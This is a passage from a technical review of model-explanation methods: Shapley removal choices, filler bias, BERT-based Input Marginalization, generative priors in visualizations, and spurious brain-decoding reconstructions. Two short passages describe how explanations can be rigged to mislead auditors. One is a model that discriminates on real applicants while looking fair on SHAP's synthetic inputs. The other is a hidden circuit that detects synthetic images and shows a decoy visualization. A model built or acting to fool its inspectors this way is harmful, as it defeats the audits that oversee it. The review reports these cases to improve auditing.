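Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither choice is right in general. For an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, the explanation should be true to the bank's model. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by credit, and set up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more. However, this result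 was close to inevitable. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional credit is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

which is exactly how much the score falls when feature $i$ moves to its average. The experiment shows that the formula answers the applicant's question, though not that it would do as well for a complicated network.

Their other example uses measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to one feature in a correlated group and none to the others. Conditional removal ranked more of the 40 genes highly because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had left out. Someone choosing genes for further experiments would want this, since the particular model hardly matters to them. But Chen and colleagues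 got similar results by using interventional removal with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Conditional credit can also help with audits. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Under conditional removal, body mass index received credit even though the model was not given it as an input. If the missing feature were race, such credit could reveal that the model was using stand-ins for it. They note that checking the correlations would also work. For most explanations of a model, they recommend interventional removal.

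*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a "catch-22". Conditional removal requires a model of how the features depend on each other, which the classifier being explained may not contain. The credit also depends on which features the researcher lists. Suppose that branches always have leaves, and that the researcher adds leaves as a third feature without changing the classifier or the pictures. With generator A, the branch and the leaves together now receive 0.087, up from 0.065 for the branch alone, and the red patch receives correspondingly less.

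Interventional removal avoids both problems but relies on the classifier's outputs for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who show that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that makes discriminatory decisions about real applicants but not about the unrealistic feature combinations that SHAP creates, so its explanations look fair. An auditor who used only realistic inputs would be harder to fool in this way.

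Researchers had not settled the matter by 2026. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional version as dominant in recent work and in the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and estimates the unknown conditional distributions with large pretrained models for tabular data, which puts an external model back into the explanation. As *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes, conditional methods inherit the errors of whatever model estimates the distribution.

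In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey call the definition of $v$ "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley methods. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that papers state such assumptions, because two explanations can disagree without either containing a mistake. People's preferences don't settle which version to use either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that draws every missing feature separately, which breaks all the correlations and so creates even more impossible inputs than ordinary interventional removal.

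### Gray squares, black squares and inpainting

Strict interventional removal in a photograph would mean replacing a region with the same region of another photograph chosen at random. Researchers usually fill the region with gray, black or blurred pixels instead, which is simpler. This requires no generator, but the classifier may respond to the filler.

Agarwal and Nguyen found that it often does. They studied LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions in a picture, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each region matters. When the hidden regions were filled with gray, the classifier labeled about 20.5% of the altered pictures "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). When an inpainter filled them, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

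Simple fillers also leave information about the removed object in the picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the birds in 1,000 photographs, a classifier still named the right species 26.4% of the time. With gray filler it was still right 13.3% of the time, probably because the outline remained visible. Inpainting reduced accuracy to 8.9% and random noise reduced it to 4.4%, but noise makes the picture very unnatural.

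They then added the inpainter to three explanation methods and ran several tests. One checked whether the explanation highlighted the labelled object, and LIME's error rate fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a correct explanation of a classifier that relies on the background would fail the test. Another test grayed out pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's falling probability. A smaller area is better, and LIME's fell from 0.1355 to 0.1171. This is more convincing, because the test probably favoured the original LIME, which also grays out pixels.

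Inpainting also made the classifier's probability steadier. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a patch across a picture and measured how much the probability changed while the patch was outside the object's bounding box. The average change was 0.09 with a gray patch and 0.04 with inpainting. They count this as an improvement, and it probably is for most pictures. But the probability would also stay steady if the inpainter restored a shortcut, such as the water around a ship.

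In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the name "missingness bias" to the distortion that a filler causes in a classifier's predictions. They blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and found that the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This happened even when they removed the least important squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions had little to do with its contents.

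The bias made LIME nearly useless for this classifier. Jain and colleagues explained each decision with eight different filler colours, and the explanations agreed with each other hardly more than random ones would. Blacking out the regions LIME ranked highest changed the classifier's decision about as quickly as blacking out random regions.

Jain and colleagues propose a solution that needs no filler. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and processes them as a set, so a program can leave some patches out, and no generator can add a branch in their place. The transformer they tested usually kept its original answer when large parts of the picture were missing, or chose a related class. LIME's explanations of it also did clearly better than random ones. However, a convolutional network needs a complete picture, so this doesn't help with a ResNet. They could make a ResNet tolerate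 black squares by training it on pictures with half the patches removed, but that produces a different classifier.

### Correcting the classifier's output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave both the filler and the classifier's weights alone and correct the output. They give the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black squares cover other parts of the scan. To measure such a bias, they compare how often the classifier predicts each class with and without missing features:

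$$\text{bias} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\text{class frequencies with features missing}\,\|\,\text{class frequencies on complete inputs}\bigr)$$

If a classifier answers "healthy" for half of all complete scans and for 90% of partly covered ones, the bias is 0.37.

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, passes the classifier's logits $z$ through a linear correction $Wz + b$. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a partly covered input matches the original prediction for the complete input. This optimization problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing features.

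On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did, although retraining worked better for the brain scans. The MCal paper concludes that this bias is often superficial. If so, one of the main arguments for using an inpainter weakens, because a correction that takes little compute could make gray or black squares acceptable.

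The experiments don't establish this yet. The "replacement" method in their comparison used average pixel values for images, not a generative inpainter. The measure also depends only on overall class frequencies, so a classifier that ignored the scan and guessed "healthy" half the time would have a bias of zero in the example above. And when a black square covers the tumour itself, MCal still trains the correction to predict "tumour", although a good explanation should show that covering the tumour matters. Sridhar and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP identified more useful regions after the correction, but these explanations describe the corrected classifier, which may treat partial scans differently from the original classifier.

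### Why predictable words get almost no credit

The clearest evidence against infilling comes from text. In 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed Input Marginalization, which measures how much a word matters by hiding it and asking BERT what could stand in its place. The method averages the classifier's score over BERT's suggestions, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar s = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; s(x_{-i}, w)$$

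Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$. The word's credit is the difference in log-odds between the original score and this average:

$$a_i = \log_2\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} - \log_2\frac{\bar s}{1-\bar s}$$

This is conditional removal of one word at a time, with BERT as the external generator.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, noticed that BERT's suggestions include the original word. Let $\pi$ be the probability that BERT gives to that word, and let $r$ be the average score with the other suggestions. Then $\bar s = \pi s(x) + (1-\pi) r$, so

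$$s(x) - \bar s = (1-\pi)\,\bigl(s(x) - r\bigr)$$

The second factor describes the classifier. The first depends only on BERT, and it approaches zero as the word becomes easier to predict.

One of their examples is a film review that calls a movie "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.9793, followed by "rolling" at 0.0050. Suppose that the classifier gives the review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and that any other word in this position would lower it to 0.05. The decision then depends entirely on "stepping". But the average is

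$$\bar s = 0.9793 \times 0.95 + 0.0207 \times 0.05 \approx 0.931$$

and the credit is $4.25 - 3.76 = 0.49$. With the replacements alone, the credit would be $4.25 - (-4.25) = 8.5$. BERT's confidence has removed about 94% of it.

Pham and colleagues describe near-zero credit for such words as unavoidable. This is true when credit is measured as a difference in probability, but not always when it is measured in log-odds. If the original score were 0.9996 instead of 0.95, the log-odds credit would be 5.7, compared with 15.5 for the replacements alone. The shrinkage is still large, but a very confident classifier can partly offset it.

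Predictable words are common. In three datasets, BERT's first guess was the original word between 49% and 65% of the time, and its correct guesses had an average probability above 0.8. Whole phrases can lose credit because their words are predictable. In one example, a classifier must decide whether a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons contradicts one about people preparing cars. BERT can guess each of "hot", "air" and "balloons" from the other two with a probability above 0.96, so each word gets almost no credit, although together they create the contradiction.

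Pham and colleagues point out that trying to fix this by leaving the original word out of the average makes the sentence unnatural again, because BERT gives the remaining words very low probabilities.

In Janzing and colleagues' example, conditional removal gave credit to a feature that the model didn't use, whereas here it takes credit away from a word that the classifier does use. Both errors come from correlation between features. If two features are always equal, removing only the one the model uses changes nothing, because its value can be inferred from the other. Near-zero credit for "stepping" might be acceptable to someone who wants to know what the word adds to the rest of the sentence. But it is wrong as a measure of what the classifier relies on, and the credit would be about the same for almost any classifier.

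### Tests of Input Marginalization

Pham and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the weights in the classifier's last layer with random ones, which should change the explanation. Words such as "hot" and "air" stayed near zero in all three attempts. Across the film reviews, 62% of words switched between positive and negative credit, compared with 71% for a method that deletes each word and measures the change in log-odds. The gap is moderate, so Input Marginalization responds to the classifier, but less than it should.

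Kim and colleagues reported that Input Marginalization beat simpler methods. Their test replaced the words each method ranked as most important with BERT's suggestions and measured how far the classifier's probability fell. Pham and colleagues suspected that this test favoured Input Marginalization, which also uses BERT, so they reran it and added a version that deletes the words instead. Lower scores are better.

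| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input Marginalization | Deleting each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | BERT replacement | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT replacement | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method ranks higher when the test removes words the same way the method does. The ranking on film reviews also reversed when the replacement words came from RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. Neither version of the test can show which method is better. Pham and colleagues warn that several other common tests have the same bias.

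They therefore used a test that removes the highest-ranked words from every example, trains new classifiers on what remains, and measures their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means that the removed words carried more information about the label. The original accuracy was 92.6%. Removing the top 10% of words reduced it to 74.59% when simple deletion ranked the words and to 76.22% when Input Marginalization did. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the differences in the other five comparisons, which removed more words or replaced them using BERT, were not. With six comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. The experiment provides no evidence that Input Marginalization is better, and only weak evidence that it is worse.

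Accuracy after retraining shows how informative the removed words are in the data. This differs slightly from faithfulness, because the new classifiers can learn to use words that the original one ignored. Pham and colleagues also compared the explanations with words that people had marked as important. Simple deletion generally agreed better with people's choices, but this comparison mostly measures plausibility.

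One reason infilling didn't help is that deleting a single word without filling the gap did little harm. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

### When infilling helps

LIME removes about half the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Pham and colleagues filled these larger gaps with the words BERT rated most likely, and this time the explanations improved. The table shows the accuracy on film reviews after retraining without the highest-ranked words. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation.

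| Words deleted | LIME | LIME with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

This test deletes words, so the shared use of BERT can't explain the result. The improvement also appeared when the test replaced words using BERT, although it almost vanished at 30%. Agreement with the words people marked became slightly worse.

The Input Marginalization formula may explain why the two methods behave differently. With half the sentence missing, BERT has less context and probably restores the original words less often, so $1-\pi$ is larger and the attribution reflects more of the classifier's response. Unnatural input is also a much bigger problem when so much is removed. Pham and colleagues suggest that infilling may be more useful for phrases than for single words. For example, removing all of "hot air balloons" would prevent BERT from using some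 of its words to guess the others.

They also repeated the LIME experiment after training BERT further on film reviews, which changes the generator but keeps the classifier. The accuracies after deletion were similar, at 74.2%, 70.9% and 70.5%. But such averages can hide differences between individual explanations, since two generators could lead LIME to highlight different but equally informative words.

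## Measuring how much the generator contributes

Pham and colleagues came close to measuring contamination directly by retraining BERT while keeping the classifier the same. Researchers more often change the classifier, remove the information that the explanation should depend on, or test whether the explanation predicts anything about real inputs. A method can pass any of these tests and still show features that came from its generator.

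### Changing the classifier

A weight randomization test, which scrambles the classifier's weights, showed that Input Marginalization's credit for predictable words hardly depended on the classifier. A large change in the explanation is less informative. Suppose the scrambled classifier gives every picture about the same score, so that the tilted distribution matches the generator's ordinary output. With generator A from the worked example, scrambling lowers the share of pictures with a red patch from 94% to 10%, and the share with a branch from 87% to 39%. The method easily passes the test, but the original classifier ignored branches, so the drop in their share doesn't show that the classifier used them.

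Planting a feature makes the test more specific. If the feature appears in the explanation, the generator can draw it and the search can find it. The generator may still be unable to draw other features, and it may have added some that nobody planted.

Zhou and colleagues also used the same generator for different targets. They used EnergyDPS to make four pictures for each of 100 neurons in DINOv3 and each of 100 learned features, and GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The sets passed the researchers' threshold for 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features. If the diffusion model had drawn the same object four times regardless of the target, the two percentages would have been similar. The result doesn't show that every part of the shared concept belongs to the feature, since the diffusion model could still add a court to every picture of a tennis ball.

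### Comparing with the generator's ordinary output

A researcher can also switch the score off and look at what the generator produces unaided. For exact samples from the tilted distribution, subtracting this baseline leaves only the classifier's contribution:

$$\log\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} - \log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} = \beta\,[s(x_1) - s(x_2)]$$

Among generator A's ordinary pictures with a red patch, 90% have a branch. After tilting, 90% still do, so the branch makes no difference to the score. But a researcher has to know to look only at pictures with red patches, because branches become more common in the full set of pictures.

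Zhou and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes. They used KID, which, like FID, is lower when two sets of pictures have similar statistics. Two sets of unguided pictures differed by 0.32. Guided pictures differed from unguided ones by 29.7 when the feature's average activation was 6.2, and by 64.7 when it was 16.2. The score therefore has a large effect on the pictures. But a single distance doesn't show which changes raise the score and which merely accompany those that do. With generator A, both the extra red patches and the extra branches would increase the distance.

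### Changing the generator

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model in EnergyDPS, which was trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Across 100 features, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations, and that readers should interpret an explanation relative to its prior.

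Comparing two diffusion models is the right kind of experiment, but quality scores are the wrong measure, because they might hardly have changed even if every picture for a tennis-ball feature had turned into a face. The paper's rating study already included short descriptions of what each set of pictures had in common. Comparing such descriptions between the two models would have shown how often a feature's apparent meaning depended on the model.

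Even a well-measured swap has a blind spot. Suppose generators A and B explain the same classifier with the same $\beta$. Subtracting one explanation from the other gives

$$\log\frac{q_A(x_1)}{q_A(x_2)} - \log\frac{q_B(x_1)}{q_B(x_2)} = \log\frac{p_A(x_1)}{p_A(x_2)} - \log\frac{p_B(x_1)}{p_B(x_2)}$$

The score cancels out, so the swap detects contamination only where the generators disagree. Replacing A with B changed the share of branches greatly, but a new model trained on the same photographs as A would have left the share about the same, and the measured contamination would have been close to zero.

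Agreement between two generators is weak evidence that a result reflects the classifier if they learned from similar data, even if one is a GAN and the other a diffusion model. The evidence is stronger if the researcher chose training data that differ in the suspected correlation. Disagreement shows that at least one generator is affecting the result, but not which one represents the classifier more accurately.

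### Two generators and the same neurons

The most thorough generator swap comes from neuroscience. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) used two generators to find pictures that strongly activate neurons in the visual areas of monkeys' brains. This is activation maximization applied to a brain instead of a classifier. A monkey saw each generated picture for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded the response of one neuron or a small group. An evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, then used the firing rates to choose latent codes for the next round of pictures.

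One generator was DeePSim, which mostly produces textures and fragments and belongs to the same family that Nguyen and colleagues used for DGN-AM in 2016. The other was BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet to generate whole, realistic objects. Wang and Ponce randomly mixed images from the two searches so that changes in the monkey's attention or in recording quality would affect both equally.

At one site, the search with DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and the search with BigGAN produced a bird-like creature standing on grass. The firing rates were statistically indistinguishable. Both pictures contained a similar curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN picture. A researcher who had only that picture could easily have concluded that the site responds to birds.

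The generator also affected whether the search worked. The table shows how many searches significantly raised the firing rate. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, V4 is an intermediate area, and PIT is a later area that contributes to object recognition.

| Area | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

If the search had used only BigGAN, the V1 neurons would have seemed to have no preferred images. A failed search through a generator's images is therefore poor evidence about the target. The same was true when Lang and colleagues' ordinary GAN could generate only healthy retinas.

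Wang and Ponce used the internal features of an image classifier to measure how similar the two pictures for the same site were. The average similarity was 0.414 for pictures from the same site and 0.397 for pictures from different sites, a small but statistically significant difference. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a pair from the same site is more similar than a pair from different sites only about 56% of the time. Most of what this measure detects therefore has little to do with which neurons guided the search.

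Wang and Ponce argue that the neurons respond to small local patterns, which comparing whole pictures could easily miss. They also mapped which parts of each picture best predicted the firing rate. The maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 at the same site and 0.004 at different sites. The higher correlation at the same site supports their interpretation, though 0.13 is low.

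A generator can also share biases with the network it is used to explain. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) points out that DeePSim generators learned from the features of convolutional classifiers, which might make them unusually good at activating such networks. It suggests trying BigGAN for comparison. When Wang and Ponce compared the two on artificial networks, DeePSim produced higher activations in every layer they tested, even the last, where units represent whole classes. They attribute this to classifiers' bias toward texture over shape, but DeePSim's training on classifier features might also explain it.

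### Removing the signal

A more drastic test is to destroy the information that a picture should depend on and check whether a convincing picture still appears. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. These methods first translate brain activity into the features of a neural network, and a generator then turns the features into a picture.

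They tested two methods that use CLIP features and diffusion models, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both had produced realistic results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains up to 30,000 brain responses per person. For StableDiffusionReconstruction, the researchers took each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue in the scan) and shuffled its values across the test pictures, so that the data no longer corresponded to anything the person had seen. They then followed the method's published procedure of generating five pictures and keeping the one most similar to the actual test picture. Some of the results still looked convincing.

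This could happen partly because the dataset's pictures fall into about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the same groups appear in the training and test sets. A method can therefore do well by predicting the group and using the diffusion model to generate a typical example. Shirakawa and colleagues call this a combination of classification and hallucination.

Several further tests supported this account. When one group was removed from the training data, the predicted features for that group's pictures tended to land in other groups, and the methods often identified the correct group 0% of the time. In another test, the predicted CLIP features were compared with those of the correct picture and the 8,859 training pictures, and the correct picture was almost never the closest.

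Another test used a dataset whose test pictures came from new categories and included simple geometric shapes. Even for the shapes, the diffusion methods produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the originals. An older method, iCNN, gave much more faithful results. It also uses a pretrained image generator, so using a generator doesn't by itself make a reconstruction spurious. The difference probably comes from the features, since iCNN has to match detailed activations from several layers of an image classifier, while CLIP's features leave most of the details to the diffusion model.

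A recovery check separates the generator's errors from errors in reading the brain. It skips the brain scan and gives each generator the true features of the original picture. In this check, the diffusion methods returned pictures of similar things that looked clearly different from the originals, so they would have changed the details even with a perfect reading of the brain.

A strong prior can also help. When Shirakawa and colleagues tried to recover pictures from single layers of a 19-layer classifier, changing pixels directly worked reasonably well up to about layer 11. A network that imposed only general image structure extended this to layer 13, and a generator trained on natural pictures extended it to layer 15. They could confirm the improvement because they had the original pictures, but there is no original to compare with when someone visualizes a classifier's "dog sled" unit.

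### Why realism is weak evidence

In a later analysis, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use Bayes's rule to explain why such pictures mislead people. Let $T$ mean that a reconstruction really carries information from the brain, and let $C$ mean that it passes some test. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(T \mid C)}{\Pr(\neg T \mid C)} = \frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(\neg T)} \times \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

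The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which determines how much passing the test should change anyone's mind. A realistic picture used to be good evidence that a method could read the brain, because methods that couldn't rarely produced one. Diffusion models produce realistic pictures whether or not the method reads the brain.

Kamitani and Shirakawa compare two tests using assumed probabilities. The last column shows the updated belief that the reconstruction is genuine, starting from 20%.

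| Test | Genuine reconstruction passes | Spurious one passes | Likelihood ratio | Belief after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture looks realistic | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| The picture identifies the target among 100 candidates | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 96% |

The same reasoning applies to a single feature of an explanation. In the worked example, one classifier ignores branches and the other responds to them. With generator A, branches appear in 87% of the pictures for the first classifier and about 97% for the second, so seeing a branch in one picture has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. With generator B, the figures are 39% and 87%, and the ratio is 2.2. A large set of pictures could tell the two classifiers apart even with generator A, but only if the researcher knew that a classifier that ignores branches would still produce them in 87% of pictures.

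An identification test is weaker evidence if the researcher generates five pictures and counts a success when any of them passes. A spurious method then gets five chances. If the attempts are independent, its success rate rises from 1% to 4.9%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to about 20. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend running the whole procedure, including any selection of the best pictures, on data without the signal.

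The wrong alternatives also matter. Suppose a test offers the correct picture and one other, and a method recognizes categories perfectly but nothing within them. With $k$ equally common categories, Shirakawa and colleagues' formula gives its accuracy as

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac12 + \left(1-\frac1k\right)$$

This is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, although the method knows nothing about the particular picture.

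A test can also be circular. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis in which pictures made from decoded CLIP features achieved about 75% accuracy when measured by CLIP features, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when measured by pixel correlation. Altmeyer and colleagues' unfaithfulness measure and the deletion tests for text are similarly biased towards methods that share their assumptions.

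Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose measuring how much of a score depends on the brain data by running the same pipeline on data from a different trial and subtracting the new score from the original. Suppose a method identifies the right picture 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. If its accuracy falls to 50% with data from a trial in another category, all of its advantage over chance depends on the brain data. If its accuracy falls only to 75% with data from another trial in the same category, only a sixth of that advantage depends on anything more specific than the category. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

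For classifiers, weight randomization resembles the easier comparison with another category. A harder comparison would use a second classifier that differs only in the suspected feature. For the dog-sled classifier, this could be a network trained on dog sleds both with and without snow. If the pictures for both classifiers were equally snowy, the snow would be very little evidence about the original classifier. Even a clear difference would not prove that every visible detail came from the classifier, a qualification Zhang and colleagues also make about brain data.

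Their review also includes figures showing that identification accuracy depends on the brain signal. In one benchmark, people matched a picture to one of two reconstructions, one of which came from a different brain pattern. The same method, and so the same generator, produced both. With the MindEye2 method, people chose correctly 90.6% of the time when the brain data came from someone looking at a complex scene, and 64.8% when the person was only imagining it. For simple shapes, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing.

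### Predicting responses to real pictures

An explanation should also help people predict what a network does with real pictures. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) found that a new picture's similarity to those generated for a neuron predicted how the neuron would respond. MACO's pictures passed a similar test in which people made the predictions.

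*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites studies with human participants, including Borowski and colleagues (2021) and Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of feature visualizations. Comparing generated pictures with real photographs that activate the same unit is especially useful, because photographs are the obvious alternative. If people predict the unit's responses just as well from photographs, the generator has added little that helps them.

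A wrong explanation can still produce good predictions. Suppose that real photographs have the same proportions as generator A's pictures, and that a viewer believes the classifier responds to branches when it actually responds to red patches. Given one photograph with a branch and one without, the viewer expects the one with the branch to score higher. A photograph with a branch has a red patch 23% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a photograph without one. When the two scores differ, the viewer's prediction is therefore correct about 95% of the time. To expose the mistake, the test has to include photographs that break the correlation, such as a pair in which one has a red patch but no branch and the other has a branch but no red patch.

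Geirhos and colleagues show that a visualization can also be completely unrelated to how a network treats real photographs. They added a small circuit to an ImageNet classifier so that one unit responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut when someone visualizes it. A detector $E$ outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. If $F$ is the activation of a feather unit, $D$ that of a donut unit and $k$ a very large number, the new unit computes

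$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E))$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A = F$. During visualization, the second term is zero and $A = D$, so the search produces a picture of a donut. The researchers replaced the visualizations of a whole layer in this way, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical without changing that network's accuracy. This second method needed no detector, because synthetic pictures activate units much more strongly than photographs do.

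These visualizations came from the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, which uses no external generator, so avoiding one doesn't protect against such tricks. A strong generator might even make the tricks harder to carry out, since its pictures look more like photographs and activate units less extremely. But a developer who knew which generator an auditor planned to use could still train the detector on that generator's output.

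Networks that nobody has tampered with can have a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared the units that a visualization activates in each layer with those that real photographs of the same class activate. For reference, they also measured how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class and for two of different classes. They found that networks process visualizations largely along different paths from photographs, and concluded that the visualizations don't explain how networks process natural pictures. They also proved that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, so a researcher would already need to know a great deal about the network to rely on it.

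The same check would work on generated pictures, but it could give contaminated pictures better scores. If generator A adds a branch to a picture of a bird, the network's activations will probably look more like those for real photographs of birds, whether or not the branch affects the bird score. VITAL would also have an advantage, because it is designed to match the activations of real photographs.

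### Which tests counterfactual studies use

Research on visual counterfactuals has mostly not measured how much the generator contributes. In a review of earlier methods, Bender and colleagues found that researchers mainly measured image quality, for example with FID, and how little the picture changed, for example by counting the changed attributes of a face. A generator that makes small, attractive edits can do well on these measures even if it adds the same irrelevant detail every time. Only one of the reviewed methods, DiME, came with a measure of how much several counterfactuals for the same picture differ.

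Recent studies have added better tests. Bender and colleagues, and later Zeid and Bender, repaired classifiers that had planted shortcuts. Sobieski and colleagues edited randomly assigned regions, and Augustin and colleagues checked their findings on real photographs. Zeng and colleagues still relied mainly on measures of image quality, decision changes and side effects.

None of these tests replaces one generator with another while keeping the classifier and the search the same. Lang and colleagues came closest when they compared StylEx with an ordinary GAN. They counted how many decisions changed, which could reveal features the GAN failed to draw, but not irrelevant ones that it added. Swapping generators would be particularly useful for investigating the blond hair and blue eyes in Zeid and Bender's counterfactuals. They could repeat the search with a generator trained on portraits in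 which hair and eye colour vary independently. If the eyes still turned blue, the classifier would be the more likely cause.
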